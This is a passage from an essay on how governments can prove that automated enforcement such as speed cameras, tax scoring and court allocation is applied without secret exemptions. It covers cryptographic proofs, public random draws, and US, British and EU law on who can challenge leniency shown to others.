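A city can prove that it applied a secret rule consistently even if the rule itself exempts the powerful. Suppose the sealed rule fines every car going at least 11 miles per hour over the limit, except for 500 listed plates. If the city commits to that rule in January and follows it exactly, every proof it publishes will be valid, including those for councillors who were not fined because their plates are listed.

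Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that regularity doesn't make a rule good, and want an oversight body to check the sealed code against the statute. For the public to be sure without reading the code, the city also has to prove that the driver's identity doesn't affect the result. Kroll and colleagues suggest having the software decide each case a second time with one detail changed, such as the person's gender, and proving that the answer stays the same.

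That works well for gender but badly for number plates, because the city would have to try 1,000,000 of them for each case. Splitting the software in two would be easier. The part that decides on a fine would receive the speed, the limit and a yes-or-no answer on whether the car was exempt, but never the plate. The city could prove that this part had no other information, so the yes-or-no answer would be the only way to favour a particular plate.

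Each emergency service could digitally sign a list of its own vehicles. The city would then prove that every car it exempted was on a signed list, without revealing which car it was. It would also have to prove that an ambulance was on a call, using signed dispatch records. A councillor's car would not be on any of the lists, so the city could not produce a valid proof for it. A dishonest police chief could still add a friend's car to the police list, so an inspector would have to check the lists.

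Removing the plate still leaves clues to who is driving. A higher threshold on the street where the mayor lives would pass all these tests, and so would the tax setting for returns with income from more than 300 businesses. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objected to Kroll and colleagues' approach on related grounds, arguing that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. Similarly, a tax office whose targets steer its staff away from complicated companies could prove that it applied its rule perfectly to every return and still never examine one of those companies.

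### Records that never entered the system

A proof of equal treatment cannot cover data that was never entered. If a roadside camera discards a councillor's photograph, the city makes no commitment to the record and does not have to prove anything about it. Kroll and colleagues describe the opposite problem in the lottery that the United States uses to award some visas, where an official could add fake entries and give the winning places to friends. They note that this makes it hard to prove that the entries in the draw match the people who applied.

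Entering false data hides an exemption as well as leaving data out does. If someone records a car's speed in a 30 zone as 29 instead of 52, the driver gets no fine, and the city can still give a valid proof that it applied the rule correctly to the recorded speed.

The city can reduce both risks by having the camera assign each record a number and a digital signature the moment it takes the photograph. A missing number would then show that someone had removed a record, and a changed speed would no longer match the signature. An independent body would have to control the camera's signing key. A separate sensor in the road could count the cars, in case someone had set the camera not to photograph certain ones.

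The city also has to commit to any later changes in a case. If an official cancels a fine after two weeks and the city publishes nothing new, the public record will still show that the driver was fined.

### What the proofs cost

A speed rule involves only a few comparisons, so proving one decision should take an ordinary computer little time. Proving an AI model's answer takes much more computation, because a single answer can involve billions of multiplications and the proof has to account for all of them.

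In 2024, zkLLM could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable values) in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Leading AI models are far larger than either. Proving times have been falling fast, so anyone planning a system in late 2026 should get current figures before ruling out a larger model.

Suppose a tax office uses an AI model to score 1,000,000 returns, and proving each score takes 15 minutes. The office can't prove only the scores of the returns it selects, because any favoured taxpayers' returns would be among those it passes over. Proving every score would take one machine about 28 years.

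The office could instead commit to all the scores and then prove only a random sample. If it had secretly altered 500 scores, a sample of 5,990 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Those proofs would take 60 machines about a day. A single score that the office couldn't prove would be strong evidence of tampering, which a year without a fine is not. The office mustn't choose the sample itself, because it could leave out the altered scores.

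### Drawing cases by public lot

Verifiable random selection solves that problem, and it is useful even without the more advanced cryptography. With an ordinary random-number generator, an official who dislikes the result can rerun the draw, and nobody can tell afterwards. Insiders can also tamper with the draw itself. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of a US lottery association who was convicted of planting software on the computer that controlled the draw and using what he learned to buy winning tickets.

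Their remedy is to base the whole draw on one random number, called a seed, and to choose it in public. A tax office that wanted to examine 5,000 of 1,000,000 returns could do it in three steps:

1. The office numbers the returns, fixes their order and publishes a commitment to the list.
2. At a public event, people who don't trust one another each roll dice, and the combined results become the seed.
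3. Software hashes the seed together with each return's number, and the office examines the 5,000 returns with the lowest results.

Anyone who knows the seed can repeat the third step and get the same 5,000 numbers. Taxpayers would know their own numbers but not each other's. The order of the steps matters because an official who already knew the seed could give a friend a number that wouldn't come up. Since several people roll dice, the result is unpredictable even if only one of them rolls honestly.

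Each return has a 0.5% chance of selection. If the office wanted to protect 500 friends, the chance that the draw would pick at least one of them is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. To keep them all out, someone would have to remove their returns before the first step, which would leave the list with fewer entries than the number of returns filed.

A random draw finds less evasion per examination than a good scoring formula, so a tax office would use it for only part of its work. It also can't ensure that the examiner is competent or honest. But the draw doesn't depend on secrecy, so the office can publish everything about it and still keep its scoring formula secret.

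The invented city could use the same method to send an inspector 100 "unreadable" photographs and 100 cancelled fines each week, so that no official would pick the cases. The city would have to make the draw before it destroyed the photographs.

Poland's courts could replace their hardware random number generator with a public seed, so that a defendant could repeat the draw that assigned the judge. The court would also have to commit to the judges' workload scores before anyone knew the seed. The software draws only from the judges with the lowest scores, so someone who could edit the scores could keep a strict judge out of the pool.

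## Who can challenge an exemption given to someone else

Even if the journalist can show that the invented city never fines its councillors, somebody still has to bring that evidence to a court or regulator that can act on it. The councillors have no reason to complain. A driver the city has fined can go to court, but mainly to dispute her own fine. A resident the city has never fined would usually fail if she challenged the exemption in an American federal court, though some European routes are more open.

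### What a fined driver has to prove

A fined driver could argue that the city enforces the speed limit selectively. She would need the city's records to prove it, and the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) makes such records hard to get.

Federal prosecutors in California charged a group of black men with dealing crack cocaine. The men suspected that prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. As evidence, they offered a list of the 24 similar cases that the public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with black defendants. The trial judge ordered the government to list its comparable cases from the past three years, with each defendant's race, and to explain how it chose whom to charge. The government refused, and the judge dismissed the charges.

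The Supreme Court sided with the government. It held that defendants who want these records must first offer some evidence that prosecutors did not prosecute similar people of another race, and the list of 24 cases included no such people. This requirement is close to circular, because most of the evidence about people who were not prosecuted is in the files the defendants want to see.

The Court had serious reasons for this requirement. The Constitution gives the power to prosecute to the executive, and courts presume that prosecutors act properly. Searching old files takes prosecutors away from other work and can reveal their strategy. The Court also thought the men could have obtained the evidence by looking for people of other races whom California had prosecuted for the same conduct, and whom federal officers knew about but had not charged. Yick Wo had met the same requirement in 1886,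 but the people he compared himself with ran laundries that anyone could find. Similar evidence about a camera is harder to get because people on the street can't tell when it has skipped a car.

One of the Court's arguments was weaker. It refused to assume that people of all races commit all types of crime, because more than 90% of the people sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were black. Those figures cover only people whom prosecutors had charged, so they can't show whom prosecutors had left alone.

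In *United States v. Bass* (2002), a death penalty case, the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a defendant who relied on national charging statistics. It held that overall figures didn't show how people in his position were charged. A strict judge could similarly object that the journalist's check of 40 officials doesn't show that any of them was speeding.

Three federal appeals courts have since required less evidence when the complaint is about police or investigators, because the special presumption applies to prosecutors. A city's camera office is more like an investigator than a prosecutor, so a fined driver has good reason to cite those rulings.

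### When almost everyone else was left alone

The Supreme Court has accepted easier proof from people who say that officials arrested them for something they said. Police at a rowdy winter sports festival in Alaska arrested Russell Bartlett for disorderly conduct and resisting arrest. He said the real reason was that he had earlier refused to talk to one of the officers.

Bartlett lost his case in the Supreme Court (*Nieves v. Bartlett*, 2019) because the police had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think he had committed a crime. The Court reasoned that in such cases it is hard to tell whether the officers acted out of spite or because of the crime. It made an exception for offences for which police usually don't arrest people. A vocal critic arrested for jaywalking, for example, can sue if she has objective evidence that police don't arrest other jaywalkers.

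Sylvia Gonzalez, a new councillor in a small Texas town, tried to use this exception. She had helped organise a petition to remove the city manager. After a council meeting, the petition turned up in her binder, and she spent an evening in jail on a charge of removing a government record. She searched ten years of the county's records and found 215 felony indictments under the same statute. They typically involved fake identity documents, and none was for trying to steal a document like a petition.

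In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Circuit went too far by requiring examples of identifiable people who had mishandled a petition in the same way and had not been arrested. If officials have never arrested anyone under an old law for a familiar kind of conduct, they have probably seen that conduct before and let it go. After the ruling, the Fifth Circuit (2024) sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Gonzalez's survey was enough.

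Gonzalez's method works when officials punish one person and leave almost everyone else alone. A critic of the council could use it if the city fined her for driving 3 miles per hour over the limit and had never fined anyone else for less than 11 over. It is little use against the list of 500 cars, because the city's records would show that it had fined about 100,000 other drivers in the same way.

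### Residents with no fine to dispute

In *Linda R. S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a Texas mother wanted the district attorney to prosecute her child's father for not paying support. The district attorney refused because the state's courts applied the criminal law only to parents of children born within marriage. The Supreme Court held that the mother had no standing, because prosecution might put the father in jail without producing any money and because a private citizen has no legal interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else.

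Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought it very odd to doubt that the threat of jail affects how people behave. He imagined a state that made murder a crime only if the victim was white, and said black people could surely challenge that law. The majority answered that a father whom Texas prosecuted could object that the state didn't prosecute unmarried fathers. That works for a public exemption, but a fined driver can't object to an exemption list she has never heard of.

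Fifty years later, Texas and Louisiana sued to make the federal government arrest more people. Under immigration statutes, the government "shall" arrest certain noncitizens, but the Biden administration had told officers to concentrate on suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent arrivals. A trial court found that this policy cost the two states money for prisons and public services.

In *United States v. Texas* (2023), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the states had no standing. The majority reasoned that a government that decides not to arrest someone isn't using force against the person who complains. It added that the president sets enforcement priorities, and that judges have no good standard for assessing those priorities because no administration has had the resources to arrest everyone. It also warned that if these states could sue, others would soon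 demand stricter enforcement of drug and gun laws. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted this reasoning, because even a dollar of harm is normally enough for standing. He relied instead on a statute that barred lower courts from ordering the arrests.

The majority took no position on whether the arrest policy was lawful. It pointed out that Congress can hold hearings or change budgets, and voters can elect someone else. Congress and voters can use those checks against a published policy, but not against an exemption they don't know about.

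A related rule protects federal agencies. Prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs that it had not approved for that purpose. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The agency has to weigh whether it would win and whether its money would do more good elsewhere, and it usually knows this better than a judge.

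The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* explains that Congress can overcome the presumption by writing into a statute when the agency must act. The Court also left room for a challenge to an agency that "consciously and expressly" adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. A secret list of exemptions doesn't fit that description because, although conscious, it is neither express nor general. Justice William Brennan described a situation closer to hidden exemptions when he wrote that the presumption would not protect a decision made in return for a bribe. Justice Thurgood Marshall wanted courts to review refusals to enforce in the ordinary way and defer to the agency unless there was some sign of abuse.

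The Court has called the power not to prosecute exclusive and absolute, but it has also described decisions not to prosecute as unsuitable for judges to review. *Law Enforcement as Political Question*, a law review article, finds these explanations hard to reconcile. The difference matters because, if the only problem is that judges are poorly placed to decide, an official may be breaking the law even when no court will hear the case.

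Residents of the invented city might do better in a state court, because the federal rules on standing don't apply there. California, for example, lets taxpayers sue to stop a local government's illegal spending or waste. A resident could argue that paying for an unlawful exemption list is wasteful, though judges may reject the argument if they think the city is using lawful discretion.

### Two British tax deals

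British courts ask whether the person bringing the case has a "sufficient interest" in it. In the 1970s the tax authority discovered that casual workers at London's newspapers were collecting their pay under false names. It agreed not to investigate the tax they had evaded in earlier years if they registered and paid what they owed from 1977–78 onwards. A small-business group asked the courts to order the authority to collect all the tax owed.

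In *R v Commissioners of Inland Revenue, ex parte National Federation of Self-Employed* (1981), the federation lost in the House of Lords. The judges found both that its interest was insufficient and that nothing indicated the tax authority had acted unlawfully, according to FLAC's *Case Summary*. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning had thought the federation's members had a genuine grievance, according to *Standing*, a textbook note from Oxford University Press.

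The two findings were connected. Lord Wilberforce said that, except in simple cases, a court can't decide who has a sufficient interest without looking at the authority's duties and how it allegedly broke them. An outsider with strong evidence of illegality can therefore get a hearing in Britain that an American federal court would refuse at the start.

UK Uncut, which campaigns against tax avoidance, got such a hearing over a deal between HMRC, the British tax authority, and the bank Goldman Sachs. The bank had used an arrangement to avoid social security contributions on payments to staff. Other companies with the same arrangement had settled in 2005, paying the contributions in full but no interest. Goldman held out for five more years, and HMRC then let it off the interest too.

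The High Court's judgment in *UK Uncut Legal Action Ltd v HMRC* (2013) describes how that happened. At a meeting in November 2010, Dave Hartnett, HMRC's most senior tax official, mistakenly recalled that there was a legal obstacle to charging interest. He also didn't realise that an internal board had to approve the deal. The board rejected the concession on interest, and Goldman threatened to withdraw from a code of conduct for banks. Hartnett warned a colleague by email of "major embarrassment" to the chancellor, HMRC and the two of them. He and one other commissioner approved the deal anyway, although HMRC's published policy was not to undercharge interest to get a quick settlement.

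The judge called the settlement "not a glorious episode" but ruled it lawful. Goldman would have kept the money even if UK Uncut had won, because an earlier ruling had allowed the campaigners to ask only for a declaration that the deal was unlawful. Still, they made HMRC explain a favourable deal in open court. In the United States, the Supreme Court's rules would probably have prevented that.

### Crime victims and business rivals

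German law lets some crime victims get a court to order a prosecution, which is what the mother in Texas wanted. German prosecutors must normally bring charges if they have enough evidence. If they drop a case, a victim who reported the crime has two weeks to complain to a more senior prosecutor. If that fails, the victim has a month to apply to a higher regional court, through a lawyer who sets out the facts and evidence.

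The procedure would not apply to the councillors, because speeding is normally a regulatory offence in Germany and the statute on such offences rules the procedure out. It wouldn't apply to a favoured tax evader either, because the victim of tax evasion is the state, not other taxpayers. Victims also can't use it when prosecutors lawfully use their discretion to drop a minor case.

EU state-aid law offers a more direct way to challenge leniency because it treats a selective exemption as a subsidy. Governments may not distort competition by favouring particular businesses, and the European Commission can order a government to recover the benefit from the business that received it. A rival can complain to the Commission, which can also investigate without a complaint.

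In 2016 the Commission decided that two Irish tax rulings had let Apple companies pay far too little tax on their profits. It ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion, plus interest. Apple and Ireland challenged the order. A lower EU court annulled it in 2020, but the EU's Court of Justice restored it on 10 September 2024.

The Apple case shows that an outside body can undo an exemption even when the government that granted it and the company that received it both want to keep it. But the case was slow, and the Commission has lost similar ones involving Fiat and Amazon. The Commission had to show that Ireland treated Apple better than its normal tax rules allowed, which is hard when the tax authority has a lot of discretion.

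Under the Commission's guidance, excusing a business from fines can also use state resources, so a delivery company on the city's list might be receiving state aid. But a small company would probably save less than €300,000 in three years, and the EU generally doesn't restrict aid below that level. Councillors driving to work aren't businesses, so state aid law wouldn't cover them.

### Complaining about a post that stays up

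Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let people challenge decisions about content. It covers decisions "whether or not" to remove a post, so someone who reports a footballer's illegal post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Complaining is free, and the person has at least six months to do it. Staff must supervise the answer, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software.

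Under Article 21, the person can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to accept the decision.

This makes a decision in someone else's favour unusually open to challenge, because the person complaining doesn't need to be the victim. It is less clear whether this covers reports of posts that are legal but break the platform's own rules. The dispute body also considers one post at a time, so it might decide that the footballer's post should come down without learning that he was on a list. A regulator could find the pattern by comparing complaints about famous users with complaints about ordinary ones, if platforms and dispute bodies kept figures for both.

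### Why an explanation rarely reveals who was spared

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where the law allows such decisions, people generally have safeguards such as the right to human review. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU has postponed most of the rules on these systems, so this right may have little effect before December 2027.

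These rights help people correct mistakes in their own cases. A driver might learn that the camera recorded a car registered to her at 52 miles per hour in a 30 zone, and reply that she had already sold it. But she would learn nothing about a councillor who drove past the same camera at 60.

In a 2025 case about a woman's credit score, the EU's Court of Justice said that a company could explain such a score by showing how different personal data would have changed it. A fined driver could try asking whether she would still have been fined with a different number plate. The operator might reply that the answer would reveal other people's data, and a separate EU law on police data lets governments restrict access further. Even an honest answer would help her only if she named an exempt plate.

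### Protecting the people who know

Engineers and officials can reveal an exemption that no outsider has noticed. UK Uncut could sue only because an HMRC lawyer had disclosed parts of the Goldman deal in 2011. His disclosures also led to a parliamentary inquiry, and the National Audit Office later hired a retired judge to review the settlement. The Guardian reported that HMRC used investigatory powers to examine the lawyer's emails and phone records.

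An EU directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, including those on state aid and corporate tax. They are protected even if their report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. A worker who reports favouritism in enforcing a city's own traffic rules may have to rely on national law, which is broader in some countries than in others.

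California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI, mainly safety staff, when they report a violation of the act or a danger of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A secret list of 500 exempt cars falls far below that threshold. An engineer at a Californian camera vendor would do better to rely on the state's older law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law.

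Whistleblower laws should make it easy to report to an inspector before going to the press. An engineer who finds 500 unexplained license plates on an exemption list can't tell whether some of them belong to undercover police. An inspector can check without exposing anyone, and the law should protect the engineer even if all 500 exemptions turn out to be lawful.

### Testing three reforms

Courts could give challengers access to records on statistical evidence alone, without requiring them to identify anyone who was spared. California has moved in this direction for race in criminal cases. Its Racial Justice Act of 2020 allows statistical evidence, and a state appeals court held in 2022 that a defendant needs only a plausible factual basis to obtain records. Automation also weakens two of the reasons behind *Armstrong*. An engineer can search a camera database much faster than a prosecutor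 can read old files, and an inspector can search it in confidence without revealing how the city catches people.

False alarms would be common. Suppose challengers test 1,000 cities, 20 of which have a secret list. Their test detects 16 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 cities without one, or 49. Only 16 of the 65 flagged cities, about a quarter, would actually have a list. A flag would therefore justify sending an inspector for a day, but not cancelling everyone's fines.

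Legislators could also give a public body standing to challenge exemptions. In *Texas*, the Supreme Court suggested that Congress might authorise particular plaintiffs to sue over weak enforcement if it had caused them concrete harm. But the court did not say it would uphold such a law, which the government's lawyer had warned might intrude on the president's powers. A state could more easily give a body standing in its own courts. At the federal level, such a body might have avoided some of the argument over standing in the Virginia lawsuit about Trump's tax immunity, but only if the president couldn't dismiss its head. Similarly, the Commission could pursue Apple because it didn't answer to the Irish government.

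A third reform would require officials to report exemptions to the legislature. The US attorney general already must tell Congress when the Justice Department stops enforcing a statute because it considers the statute unconstitutional. A broader duty could cover every instruction to exempt a named person, account or vehicle. Exemptions for undercover work could be reported confidentially.

Dickinson would probably object to a new law written for automated systems, because well-organised companies tend to shape such laws to suit themselves. A camera vendor might, for example, lobby for an exception for "technical" lists. Legislators could reduce that risk by applying the duty to every exemption, whether an officer or a computer carries it out. Dickinson prefers to let courts adapt general law case by case, but courts can't do that if nobody has standing to bring a case.

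The duty to report would help even if a dishonest official hid a favour, because the failure to report would itself be illegal and an engineer who knew about it would have a clear violation to disclose. The bigger problem is that legislators may be among the people spared, as they were in Colorado and California. The reports should therefore also go to an independent auditor, who could publish the number of exemptions in each category even if the legislature did not want them published.
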